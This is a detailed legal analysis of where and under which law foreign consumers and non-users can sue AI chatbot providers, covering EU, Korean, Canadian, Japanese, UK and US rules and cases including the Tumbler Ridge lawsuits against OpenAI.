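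The clearest sign that a trader directs its service at a country is a statement naming that country as one it serves. Other signs include paying a search engine to reach customers there, offering a language or currency that is foreign to the trader, and giving a telephone number with an international code. An email address is not evidence, because customers in the trader's own country need one too. OpenAI's published list of countries where it offers ChatGPT includes France, so the company would find it very hard to deny that it directs the service there. The answer would be less clear for an English-only chatbot with prices in dollars and no list of countries.

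The contract must also fall within the activity that the trader directed at the country, as a subscription sold through the same website does. Article 18 then lets the consumer sue either in the courts of the trader's own member state or in those of the place where the consumer lives. The second option applies "regardless of the domicile of the other party", which has included companies outside the EU since January 2015. The trader can sue the consumer only in the consumer's own country.

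A company from outside the EU that has a branch in a member state counts as based there for disputes arising from the branch's operations, but only if the branch was involved in the consumer's dealings with the company. EAPIL's *The Case-law of the Court of Justice on PIL matters in 2025* (2026) describes an order in which the Court refused to apply this rule because the branch was not involved in the consumer's contracts.

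Article 19 makes most forum clauses unenforceable against consumers. A clause can limit a consumer's choice of court only if the parties agreed to it after the dispute arose, or if both lived in the same member state and chose its courts. Otherwise it can only give the consumer more courts to choose from. The clause in Grok's terms that names two Texas counties therefore cannot prevent a subscriber in Lyon from suing in Lyon. The Regulation does not cover arbitration, so a consumer challenging an arbitration clause has to rely on the EU's rules on unfair terms.

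### Why consumers cannot pool their claims this way

Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner who founded noyb, tried to use the consumer rule on behalf of other people. He sued Facebook's Irish company in Vienna over its handling of personal data. More than 25,000 Facebook users around the world had assigned him their right to sue. His lawsuit combined his own claims with those of seven of these users, from Austria, Germany and India. According to IPPT's *Schrems v Facebook* (2018), which reproduces the judgment, he asked for €500 for each of the eight accounts, or €4,000 in total.

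Facebook argued that Schrems was no longer a consumer because he published books and gave paid lectures about his legal battles. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that he was still a consumer and could bring his own claim in Vienna (*Mr Schrems may bring an individual action in Austria against Facebook Ireland*, 2018). He could not bring seven other users' claims there, because the home-court rule protects consumers only when they themselves are parties to the case. He could not bring claims from other people living in Austria for the same reason.

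Austria's Supreme Court had told the Court of Justice that the extra claims would not greatly increase Facebook's burden. With those claims excluded, each of the 25,000 claimants would have to start a separate case over about €500, which hardly anyone would do. Schrems received €500 in 2021, when the Austrian Supreme Court upheld part of his claim.

Consumer organisations cannot use Article 18 either, but they can sometimes rely on the rules for non-contractual claims. The Netherlands has become a popular place to bring such cases because of its collective action procedure.

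### People who have no contract

The man in Lyon never agreed to any terms, so the consumer rule does not help him. Article 7(2) of the Regulation may help, because it lets a person who has suffered a wrong outside contract sue where the damage occurred.

Online material can damage a person's reputation in many countries at once. In *eDate* (2011), the Court of Justice held that victims can claim for all the damage in the member state where they have their centre of interests, usually where they live and work. Courts in any other member state where people could read the material can award damages only for the harm in that state. In a later case, the Court added that only a court with jurisdiction over all the damage can order online material to be removed or corrected. This makes the local court particularly useful to the man in Lyon, who mainly wants the chatbot to stop.

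Those judgments concerned web pages that anyone could open. A chatbot answers one user at a time and may give the next user a different answer, so a provider could argue that *eDate* does not apply. That argument would help the provider little in this case, because if the acquaintance read the false accusation in Lyon, the damage occurred there on any view.

It is harder to determine where a financial loss occurred. Suppose a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model and gives a customer ruinous advice. The customer has a contract with the bank but not with the model's provider. The European Commission acknowledges that the case law on purely financial loss is uncertain. The location of the claimant's account is not enough by itself to establish jurisdiction, and the Court has not clearly settled what else a claimant needs to show.

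Article 7(2) is also limited to defendants based in the EU. It covers OpenAI Ireland, but not a start-up whose only office is in Austin. For defendants outside the EU, each member state applies its own law to decide whether its courts can hear the case. French law is unusually generous. Article 14 of the Civil Code lets French citizens sue foreigners in French courts even if the dispute has little else to do with France, and the Regulation extends this right to everyone who lives there. In 2010, the Commission proposed common rules for all foreign defendants, but legislators adopted them mainly for consumers and employees. The Commission's 2025 report describes the result as unequal access to justice, though most member states did not consider it a problem.

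The GDPR fills part of this gap. Under Article 79, people who believe a company has broken the GDPR in handling their data can sue either where the company has an establishment or where they live. The company can be based outside the EU, as long as the GDPR covers what it does. A false criminal record attached to a real name is inaccurate personal data, so the man in Lyon can also sue under Article 79.

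### South Korea's rule and the Google case

South Korean courts have jurisdiction over a foreign company if the company or the dispute has a "substantial nexus" with the country (Chung, Lee and Lee, *Litigation 2025*, 2025). Article 42 of the Act on Private International Law, in effect since July 2022, sets a more specific rule for consumers, similar to the EU's. People who live in Korea can sue there over a contract made for private purposes if the business operated in Korea, or sought customers there from abroad, before they signed up. A forum clause agreed in advance can let consumers sue in additional courts, but it cannot stop them from suing in Korea.

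The most important decision on these clauses involved Google. In July 2014, after the leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, six Korean activists sued Google and its subsidiary Google Korea to find out whether Google had passed their personal data to others, including American intelligence agencies. Google's terms required users to sue in Santa Clara County, California.

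The Seoul High Court applied an older version of the consumer rule. It reasoned that Google had solicited Korean users and sold advertising aimed at Korea, and that the users had created their accounts on computers in Korea. It therefore concluded that their contracts were consumer contracts and that the California clause could not exclude Korean courts. On 13 April 2023 the Supreme Court of Korea (2023) rejected the American company's appeal against two of the activists. It also upheld the judgments that all six had won against Google Korea.

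The users won the right to see records of what Google had disclosed about them. The High Court had let Google withhold some information, and the Supreme Court sent that part of the case back. According to APC, an international network whose Korean member began the lawsuit, the ruling means that Google cannot refuse purely because foreign law requires secrecy. Even though the clause was invalid, the case took almost nine years to get this far, and the activists had support from organisations.

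The High Court's judgment also showed that claimants may have someone to sue in Korea. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee warned multinational companies that a local subsidiary could be liable for privacy duties even though its foreign parent ran the service.

Korean courts do not let every user sue at home. Asia Business Daily's *YouTuber with 600,000 Subscribers Facing 'Account Termination' Dismisses Lawsuit Against Google* reports that a court upheld Google's clause requiring disputes to be heard in California against a man who earned money from his videos. The court did not regard him as a consumer, and it dismissed his case without considering whether Google had treated him unfairly. People who sell AI-generated pictures or run a business through a chatbot could be treated the same way.

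### Canada

Canadian law outside Quebec gives consumers less certainty. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), a woman in British Columbia sued Facebook for using members' names and pictures in advertisements without permission. Facebook's terms required all lawsuits to take place in California, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce that requirement against her. PIAC (2017), a Canadian consumer group, asked whether courts were finally recognising the reality of consumer contracts.

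Douez had to show "strong cause" for ignoring Facebook's forum selection clause, which was not automatically void. Law Times' *Privacy Act lacking clear language needed to override forum selection clause* gives two main reasons she succeeded. The parties had grossly unequal bargaining power, and the case concerned privacy, which Canadian law treats as almost a constitutional right. A ChatGPT subscriber in Toronto who disputes a $20 charge could rely on the first reason but not the second. JD Supra notes that three judges supported this reasoning, a fourth agreed only with the result, and three dissented.

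Quebec's Civil Code lets consumers who live in Quebec sue there over a consumer contract, even if the contract has a clause giving up that right.

In a more recent case, Canadian news publishers, including the *Toronto Star*, sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024 for using their articles to train ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in an American court. In November 2025, Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court held that she had jurisdiction over some of OpenAI's operating companies, according to Sookman (2025), a Canadian technology lawyer. National Law Review's *No Office, No Problem* (2026) concludes that an American company can be sued in Canada even if its servers, employees and headquarters are elsewhere. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI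 to go ahead* (2026).

This result makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it is too foreign to be sued in Ontario. That should help a non-user about whom ChatGPT has invented a crime, because that person, like the publishers, is not suing as a ChatGPT subscriber. A subscriber still has to overcome the San Francisco clause under *Douez*, as well as the arbitration clause. Few individuals could also afford to spend two years litigating which court should hear the case, as the publishers did.

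Even if a user wins on jurisdiction, Canadian law may not cover what the company did. Eleven days after the Ontario ruling, the Federal Court struck out a class action by four authors against Meta because, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), Meta had copied the books and trained its model, Llama, in the United States. Complaints about training data are especially vulnerable to this argument. A wrongful charge to a customer in Toronto, or a false accusation that a Toronto employer reads, has a much clearer connection with Canada.

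Where the harm occurs can affect whether a person can sue at home, even for an ordinary injury. In *Judgment on appeal* (2025), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Ontario courts had no jurisdiction over foreign companies that a Canadian traveller had sued after an injury abroad.

### Japan, the UK and the United States

Unlike the EU's rule, Japan's Code of Civil Procedure lets consumers who live in Japan sue a business there even if it did not direct its activity at the country. A foreign forum clause they agreed to before the dispute generally binds them only if they choose to rely on it. A judge can still dismiss a case in special circumstances, for example if a trial in Japan would be unfair to the business.

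The UK kept the EU's consumer rule in its own legislation when the Regulation stopped applying there at the end of 2020. A subscriber in London can therefore sue an American provider in England without the court's permission to send the papers abroad. Non-users usually need that permission and must show that England is the proper place for the case. The Defamation Act 2013 sets a stricter test for defamation claims against defendants based abroad, requiring England to be "clearly the most appropriate place" to sue. The man in Lyon would therefore have a harder argument to make if he moved to London.

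American consumers have less protection from forum clauses than most of these foreign users. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), a passenger from Washington State slipped and fell on a ship off the coast of Mexico. Her ticket required her to sue in Florida, on the other side of the country, and the US Supreme Court enforced the clause. It thought such clauses saved companies money and gave passengers lower fares. American courts still check whether a clause is fundamentally unfair, but they rarely reject one because of distance alone.

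### The companies' objection

Companies complain that they cannot foresee being sued everywhere. When the EU extended its consumer rule to foreign traders, a lawyers' article on Mondaq called the new jurisdiction "exorbitant", the usual legal term for power over defendants with too little connection to a country. The problem is worst for small companies. Two developers in Texas who sell an AI app in forty countries could have to defend themselves in any of them, and a single hearing might cost more than they earn in that country in a year.

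For claims by subscribers I find little force in this.

A company chooses where to sell subscriptions and can refuse customers from any country whose courts it wants to avoid. EU legislators rejected both a proposal to treat every website as directed at any country where consumers could open it and wording that would have required a trader to target the country "in a substantial way".

The objection is stronger for non-users. A provider cannot choose whom its chatbot will make false statements about, or where those people live. The European Commission reports criticism that EU rules let claimants sue over reputation in too many courts, which wealthy claimants can exploit to exhaust journalists with lawsuits in several countries. South Korea's Act denies its courts jurisdiction under the rule for wrongs outside contract if the defendant could not have foreseen harm in Korea. That exception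 could protect a developer who never offered a service there, but it is unlikely to protect a company with a Korean-language chatbot and paying Korean subscribers.

Rules that let users sue at home do not seem to have produced many lawsuits. For *国際消費者契約を扱う日本の裁判例概観*, a survey of Japanese judgments, Yoshikawa searched a case database for "international" and "consumer contract" and found 108 results. The number could be low because suing is seldom worth the trouble.

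### Delivering the papers

Even a court with jurisdiction normally cannot proceed until the claimant has formally notified the defendant, which is called service. If the company is abroad, service usually happens under the Hague Service Convention of 1965, which covers all the countries discussed here. A Korean court, for example, sends the claim and an English translation to the American authority that handles such requests, whose contractor delivers the documents to the company. Delivery can take months. The authority has long charged $95 per request, and the claimant normally pays for the translation too.

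If the company then ignores the case, the court may have to wait before giving judgment without hearing the company's side. Under the Convention, the wait can be at least six months from the date of the request if no proof of delivery arrives. Claimants who deliver the papers informally, such as by emailing them to customer support, risk winning a judgment that other courts refuse to enforce.

Serving court papers within the EU is easier. A French court, for example, can have them delivered to a company in Dublin by registered post. This is one of the main practical advantages of OpenAI's decision to provide its services to most Europeans through an Irish company.

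### The subscriber in Seoul and the man in Lyon

The subscriber in Seoul meets the conditions of Article 42. She lives in Korea and pays for the chatbot for her own use. If the provider is OpenAI, its privacy provisions for Koreans are good evidence that it seeks customers there. A Korean court should therefore accept jurisdiction and disregard the clause naming San Francisco, which leaves the arbitration clause as her main legal obstacle. But serving the papers in the United States would cost her several times the $20 she wants back. She could avoid this by suing a Korean subsidiary, if the company has one, though the subsidiary would reply that it never signed her contract and owes her nothing. Google Korea lost its case over privacy duties, which differ from a contractual debt.

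If the provider has an Irish company responsible for the chatbot in Europe, the man in Lyon can sue at home under Article 7(2) and the GDPR. The court could consider both compensation and an order to stop the false statements, and he could serve the papers in Ireland by post. If the provider has no company in the EU, he can still use the GDPR where it applies, or Article 14 of the French Civil Code. He would then have to serve the papers in the United States and probably ask an American court to enforce any judgment he won.

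## When a foreign claimant can sue in the United States

The man in Lyon may have to ask an American court to enforce a French judgment, so he might consider suing there from the start. Jurisdiction is rarely a problem. A California court can hear any claim against a company headquartered in the state, wherever the claimant lives. But the court can decline to hear the claim, and American law may not cover harm suffered abroad.

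### Why claimants want an American court

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police, and she had opened a second account. Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom she shot at close range, survived with a brain injury and paralysis on one side of her body. Maya's family sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March, soon withdrew the case, and sued again in April in federal court in California.

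In *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026), their Canadian lawyer, John Rice, explained the move. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at about C$475,000, even for a catastrophic injury. The largest Canadian award of punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, is C$1.5 million. California generally doesn't cap damages for pain and suffering outside medical malpractice, and American punitive awards have run into the billions. British Columbia's wrongful-death statute mainly compensates for lost financial support, so the parents of a dead child can recover almost nothing.

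Rice has clients to represent, but Christopher Robinette, an independent expert and law professor in Los Angeles, made a similar point. He said that foreigners quite often bring such cases to California because damages tend to be higher there, according to CFJC Today's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

American procedure also helps claimants. Before trial, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. This process, called discovery, is broader than in most countries. A jury usually sets the damages. Lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, and a claimant who loses does not normally owe the company's legal fees.

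Discovery matters a great deal when the company holds the evidence. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported that British Columbia's government asked OpenAI for the shooter's chat records and OpenAI refused.

Someone who sues at home can still get some of this benefit. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, lets a party to a foreign lawsuit ask an American court to order a person or company in its district to hand over evidence. The judge can refuse, and the applicant needs an American lawyer. Japanese claimants already use this procedure in California to identify people who post anonymous reviews on Google. The man in Lyon could sue in France and ask a judge in San Francisco to order OpenAI to produce its records about him.

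### The user's own contract

For most ChatGPT users outside Europe, the arbitration clause is the first obstacle. A Korean subscriber who sued in San Francisco would probably end up in arbitration instead.

A subscriber who opted out of arbitration in time is in a better position. American judges treat a valid forum clause, such as the one naming San Francisco, as settling which court is convenient for the parties. The company would struggle to argue that she should have sued in Seoul, because its own contract required her to sue in San Francisco.

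Most European users have a contract with OpenAI Ireland, so they would have to show why an American court should hear a dispute with an Irish company, or why its American parent is also responsible.

Someone harmed by another person's use of ChatGPT has not accepted an arbitration clause covering that harm. But OpenAI is then free to argue that the case should be heard abroad.

### When a court sends the case abroad

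The leading U.S. Supreme Court decision on dismissing foreigners' cases for forum non conveniens is *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), which arose from a plane crash in the Scottish Highlands that killed the pilot and five passengers, all Scottish. Piper had built the plane in Pennsylvania, and Hartzell had made the propellers in Ohio. Gaynell Reyno, a legal secretary to the lawyer who filed the case, sued both companies in California on behalf of the passengers' estates. She admitted that she had chosen the United States for its more favourable law, which, unlike Scottish law at the time, could hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of negligence.

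The company must first show that another court is available. Piper and Hartzell did this by agreeing to let the Scottish courts hear the case and by giving up any defence that the claim was too late.

The judge then weighs the private interests of the two sides, including access to the evidence, the cost of bringing witnesses, and whether the court can compel unwilling witnesses to attend. In *Piper* the design records were in the United States, but the wreckage and many crucial witnesses were in Britain. The manufacturers also wanted to blame the pilot, the plane's owner and the charter company, but could not bring any of them into an American trial.

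A judge can also consider public interests, including how crowded the court is, whether it would have to apply foreign law, and whether local jurors should have to decide a dispute that has little to do with them. The Supreme Court thought Scotland had a very strong interest in the crash and doubted that one more trial in America would make American manufacturers much more careful.

When deciding whether to dismiss a case in favour of a foreign court, US courts normally give considerable weight to the claimant's choice of court. The Supreme Court held that a foreign claimant's choice deserves less weight, because a court is less likely to be convenient for someone suing outside their home country. It also held that less favourable law in the other country should ordinarily carry little weight, unless the remedy there is so inadequate that it is "no remedy at all". The Scottish families might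 receive less money at home, but they would still have a remedy, so the Court let the dismissal stand.

The rule can lead a court to treat victims of the same accident differently. *Forum Non Conveniens and Treaty Rights* (Kotuby, 2009) describes a plane crash in Italy after which one American and many Europeans sued the manufacturer, Cessna. The trial judge dismissed the Europeans' claims but only paused the American's. Some foreigners can argue that a treaty gives them equal access to American courts. South Koreans, for example, can cite a treaty signed in 1956. American judges disagree about how much weight these treaties add to a foreigner's choice of court.

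A dismissal often determines how much a claim is worth, even though in theory it only moves the case to another country. When David Robertson, an American law professor, surveyed lawyers in the 1980s about cases that courts had dismissed on this ground, fewer than 4% of those he could trace had reached trial abroad. Some of the others settled, but a company that wins such a motion can usually settle for much less. A claimant can sometimes try again in a state court if its test differs from the federal one. That is unlikely to help much in California, since the Supreme Court noted in *Piper* that California's test was almost identical to the federal one.

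### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. On 2 September, 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own complaints. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said these cases followed OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation. The province announced its own lawsuit on 21 September, saying it would spend any proceeds on the community, including a new school. By mid-November the total had reached 41 (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

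The claimants mainly allege that OpenAI should have warned the police. They say its reviewers judged in June 2025 that Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the company overruled them. In the September complaints, the claimants blame the team responsible for public relations. OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report, and its chief strategy officer called the public-relations allegation false (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Altman has apologised for not alerting the police.

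In September OpenAI asked the federal court to send the cases to British Columbia, in motions that closely follow *Piper*. The company argued that the victims, police officers, mental-health workers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a Californian court cannot compel them to give evidence (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). It also argued that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. It described California's interest as a "generalized" one in regulating companies based there (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

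The individual claimants answered on 5 November that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account worked in California. Both sides are right about where their own witnesses are, but which witnesses matter most depends on the main dispute at trial. The important evidence is in California if that dispute is whether OpenAI's staff should have called the police, but mostly in British Columbia if it is whether a call would have prevented the shooting, because that depends on what the RCMP would have done.

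The families also argued that British Columbia's law would leave some of them with little more than funeral costs. Under *Piper*, lower damages are not enough to keep a case in the United States. But parents who can recover almost nothing for a dead child are closer to having "no remedy at all" than the Scottish families were. The argument is weaker for survivors like Gebala. Her injury is the gravest in the litigation, but a Canadian court could award her substantial damages for it.

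British Columbia itself chose to sue in California, although OpenAI's strongest public-interest argument is that the tragedy is the province's concern. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, explained that the decision not to report the account took place in California. The local school district has sued there too. In *Piper*, no Scottish authority had asked an American court to hear the case. This difference makes it harder for OpenAI to cite the province's interests as a reason to dismiss the lawsuits, though the judge could still dismiss them.

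Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had issued no reported decision on the forum question by 5 December 2026. Two later developments are easy to mistake for such a decision.

On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked Corley to dismiss all 41 cases for a different reason. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment, the American constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. One claimant, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had relied on a Californian case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. If Corley accepts either of OpenAI's arguments, the claimants could lose in California without a trial. Larger damages are available in an American court, but the company can raise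 a constitutional defence there that it would not have in the same form in Canada.

On 3 December Corley ordered that the shooter's chat records be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives and some other narrow redactions. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's investigation as reasons for secrecy. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. Her order concerned public access to court records, which involves a different test from whether to send the cases to Canada, and she could still send them there. Through litigation in California, though, the public will see records that OpenAI had refused to give a provincial government.

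### OpenAI's opposite position in Ontario

OpenAI argued in Ontario that Canadian news publishers should bring their copyright case in the United States. The province's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in November, BNN Bloomberg reported. OpenAI is also arguing in California that Canadians suing there should bring their case in Canada. There is a reasonable case for holding both positions, though they look inconsistent.

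If OpenAI did most of its copying of the publishers' articles in the United States, and the engineers worked there, an American court was a sensible place for that trial. The shooting and most of the events that led to it happened in British Columbia. OpenAI can argue that in both disputes it wants the court closest to the main events.

The courts were also answering different legal questions. In Ontario, OpenAI could argue that the court had no power over foreign companies whose relevant conduct took place elsewhere. In San Francisco, where it has its headquarters, it can argue only that another court would be more suitable. The tests for declining a case also differ. A Canadian judge normally keeps a case unless another court is clearly more appropriate, whereas an American judge gives less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of court from the outset. Both courts could therefore be correct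 even if OpenAI lost in Ontario and won in California.

The argument about location is less convincing in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because the claimants are complaining about a decision by OpenAI's staff, mostly in California.

OpenAI also has a financial reason for each position. American copyright law has a broad defence of fair use, which Canadian law lacks, and British Columbia limits damages that California does not. The claimants are also choosing courts for financial reasons, as Rice says openly. If OpenAI wins its motion, it will normally have to accept the jurisdiction of British Columbia's courts, as Piper accepted Scotland's. It could not then repeat there the objection it made in Ontario.

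### American statutes and harm abroad

A foreigner whose case stays in an American court still needs a law that covers the harm. American judges presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors had bought shares in an Australian bank on an Australian exchange. They sued in New York over false figures that came from the bank's subsidiary in Florida. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that the securities statute focused on where people bought and sold shares, so misconduct in Florida was not enough.

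Judges now apply this reasoning in two steps. They first look for a clear sign that the statute covers events abroad. If they find none, they ask whether the conduct the statute focuses on took place in the United States. An AI company's decisions in San Francisco may therefore bring a case within one statute but not another.

American privacy law has sometimes protected foreigners. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court in California held that the Stored Communications Act protected the emails of an Indian citizen in an Australian prison, because Microsoft kept them on American servers. The Act may not help foreign ChatGPT users, however. When OpenAI cited it to keep the Tumbler Ridge records secret, Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

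Foreign claimants have less access to American courts under competition law. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), the Supreme Court held that foreigners who had overpaid for a cartel's vitamins abroad could not sue under American antitrust law if their loss was independent of the cartel's effects in the United States. The ChatGPT subscribers who sued Microsoft allege that it drove up prices by restricting OpenAI's access to computing power. A subscriber in Seoul making the same claim would first have to show that *Empagran* does not bar it.

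State statutes can also limit whom they protect. California's automatic renewal law, which regulates how companies charge for subscriptions and let customers cancel, protects consumers "in this state", and the state's main consumer privacy act protects its residents. OpenAI's worldwide terms specify Californian law, but that probably does not make a Korean subscriber a consumer in California. She could still sue for breach of contract, which does not depend on any of these statutes. The Tumbler Ridge claimants mainly allege negligence, so limits on statutes matter less to them too.

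### Which country's law the court applies

How much the Tumbler Ridge families gain from suing in California could depend on whether the court applies California or British Columbia law.

When the laws of two places conflict, a California court asks what interest each place has in applying its own law, and whose interest would suffer more if the court applied the other's law. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), a man from Mexico died in a car accident in California. Mexican law capped the damages for his death, but the California Supreme Court refused to apply the cap, reasoning that limits on damages protect defendants and that Mexico had no interest in protecting California defendants.

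The Tumbler Ridge families can make the same argument about British Columbia's limits and OpenAI. But the accident in *Hurtado* happened in California. In a later case, *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), the same court applied an Oklahoma rule that protected an out-of-state company, because the claimant had inhaled asbestos in Oklahoma. OpenAI could rely on that decision to argue that a place can limit liability for what happens within its borders. If the judge agreed, the families would keep American discovery and an American jury but might lose the larger damages.

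### Foreigners in American class actions

People abroad can share in an American class action without suing anyone themselves only if they fall within the class definition, the sentence in a complaint or settlement that specifies who belongs to the group. In consumer and privacy cases, the definition commonly covers only people in the United States. Apple's $95 million settlement over recordings by its voice assistant, Siri, covered owners of Apple devices who lived in the United States and its territories. Owners elsewhere received nothing from it, even if their devices had recorded the same kind of private conversation.

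Some class definitions do not depend on where people live. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 covered books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, if the copyright owner had registered them in the United States in time. A British novelist with an American registration could claim about $3,000 per book, to share with any publisher that held rights. Many foreign authors had never registered their books there, so they received nothing.

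Lawyers have sound reasons to leave foreigners out of a class action. Consumer law may differ between countries, which makes it harder to persuade a judge that everyone has the same claim. The defendant also wants a judgment or settlement that prevents people from suing again, and a foreign court may not accept that it binds someone who never took part. In a shareholder case against the French company Vivendi in 2007, a New York judge included investors from France, England and the Netherlands but excluded those from Germany and Austria because courts there might not treat the judgment as binding.

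*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists a proposed class action in California over OpenAI's collection of children's data, filed on 13 October by a mother and her two children. A foreign family would need to check whether the class definition in the complaint includes them, and check again if the case settles, because the parties often narrow the class. A "nationwide" class excludes them. Even a class of "all users" may not survive a dispute over which law applies, and OpenAI can invoke its class-action waiver against users who accepted it.

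Being left out has one advantage. A person outside the class is not bound by the result and can still sue at home.

### What this route offers for $20

An American lawsuit is nearly useless to the subscriber in Seoul. A federal court can hear a foreigner's contract claim only if more than $75,000 is at stake. A small-claims court in California would accept a smaller claim, but its filing fee is more than the $20 at stake in hers. No lawyer would take her case on contingency. OpenAI would be unlikely to raise forum non conveniens, the argument that the case belongs in another country's courts, over such a small sum.

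The man in Lyon might have enough at stake to interest a lawyer if the invented criminal record had cost him a job. But OpenAI would point out that he, his acquaintance and the employer are all in France, where a court can hear his claim, and it would probably also raise a First Amendment defense. He would do better to sue in France and use section 1782 if he needs OpenAI's records.

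## Which harms the law compensates, and under whose law

A court that agrees to hear a claim against a foreign provider must still decide which country's law governs the claim. The choice matters because countries differ on whether, and how much, to compensate people for distress, lost savings or false accusations.

### Contracts with consumers

In the EU, the Rome I Regulation of 2008 determines which law governs a contract. Under Article 6, a consumer contract is subject to the law of the consumer's home country if the business operates in that country or directs its activities there. The two sides can choose another law, but their choice cannot remove protections that are mandatory under the consumer's home law. A court in Lyon hearing a subscriber's dispute over Grok would therefore apply Texas law, as the terms provide, except where mandatory French law protected the subscriber better.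 The UK kept this rule when it left the EU.

A badly worded choice-of-law clause may not bind the consumer. Amazon's terms for Austrian customers specified Luxembourg law, and in *VKI v Amazon* (2016) the EU's Court of Justice held that such a clause is unfair if it gives consumers the impression that no other law protects them. DeepSeek's clause, which mentions only Chinese law, would probably fail this test.

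South Korea has a similar rule in Article 47 of its Act on Private International Law, as published by the Ministry of Government Legislation. The subscriber in Seoul can therefore rely on Korea's law on unfair terms even though OpenAI's contract specifies Californian law. Korea's Supreme Court applied an earlier version of the rule in the Google case and held that the Californian law clause could not take away the users' right under Korean law to learn who had received their data.

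### Wrongs outside a contract

For most other wrongs, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the company made its mistake elsewhere. For defective products, it usually applies the law of the victim's home country if the company marketed the product there. If the wrong is closely connected with a contract between the victim and the company, a court can instead apply the law that governs the contract.

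Rome II excludes defamation and violations of privacy because the member states could not agree on a rule for them, so each country uses its own. German law lets victims choose the law of the place where the harm took effect. French courts apply the law of the place where the harmful event occurred, which should mean French law for the man in Lyon, since his acquaintance read the accusation there.

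Under Article 52 of the Korean Act, the law of the place where the wrongful act or its result occurred normally applies. But if the wrong also violates an existing legal relationship between the parties, the law governing that relationship applies instead. A Korean user who sues over a harmful answer from ChatGPT might therefore have to argue under Californian law because of the user contract, while a non-user could rely on Korean law. A Korean court applying Californian or other foreign law must still refuse damages that clearly serve a purpose other than compensation, or that go far beyond what proper compensation requires.

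### What the AI statutes leave out

Neither the EU's AI Act nor South Korea's AI Basic Act gives an injured person a claim for damages. A regional court in Munich did not apply the EU's Act in a case about Google (LG München I, 2026) because the Act adds only a right to complain to a regulator. The Korean Act, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on companies and backs some of those duties with administrative fines. People in Korea still have to sue under older laws, mainly the Civil Act, which requires anyone who unlawfully causes harm, intentionally or negligently, to pay for it.

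The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made existing claims easier to prove, but would not have created a new kind of claim. Its withdrawal matters most for harms that the EU's new product rules exclude, such as discrimination by recruitment software. A rejected applicant must prove the case under national law, with whatever help that law and EU discrimination rules provide.

### Money lost on a subscription

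A wrongful charge is the easiest of these harms to prove. The subscriber in Seoul needs her cancellation email and a card statement. If she wins, she gets back her $20 with interest, which under Korean law rises to 12% a year, or $2.40, after the company receives the lawsuit. She would not normally receive anything for her annoyance.

A French subscriber would get much the same for a wrongful charge. EU law gives more help when the service doesn't work properly. Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, the consumer can demand a repair and, if that fails, get a price reduction or end the contract. For a continuous service such as a chatbot, the company must prove that the service worked properly during the period in question. The Directive also covers many services that people get in exchange for personal data, so users of a free chatbot may have rights too, although there is no price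 to refund.

In Quebec, a small purchase can lead to a much larger award. In *Richard v. Time* (2012), Jean-Marc Richard had subscribed to *Time* magazine after receiving a letter that gave the false impression he had won US$833,337 in a sweepstake. The Supreme Court of Canada awarded him C$1,000 in compensation and C$15,000 in punitive damages under Quebec's consumer law. An award like that could make a lawsuit over a deceptive chatbot subscription worthwhile, but a court would not grant it for an honest billing error.

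### False statements about a person

The Munich case arose after two related publishing companies discovered in January 2026 that Google was linking them to a scam. When someone typed the name of their online shop, the search engine suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, then described the shop as a scam, citing subscription traps and invoices for services nobody had ordered. The summary had mixed up the publishers with unrelated businesses.

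The publishers complained on 2 February by email and then through Google's online form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May the court granted an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

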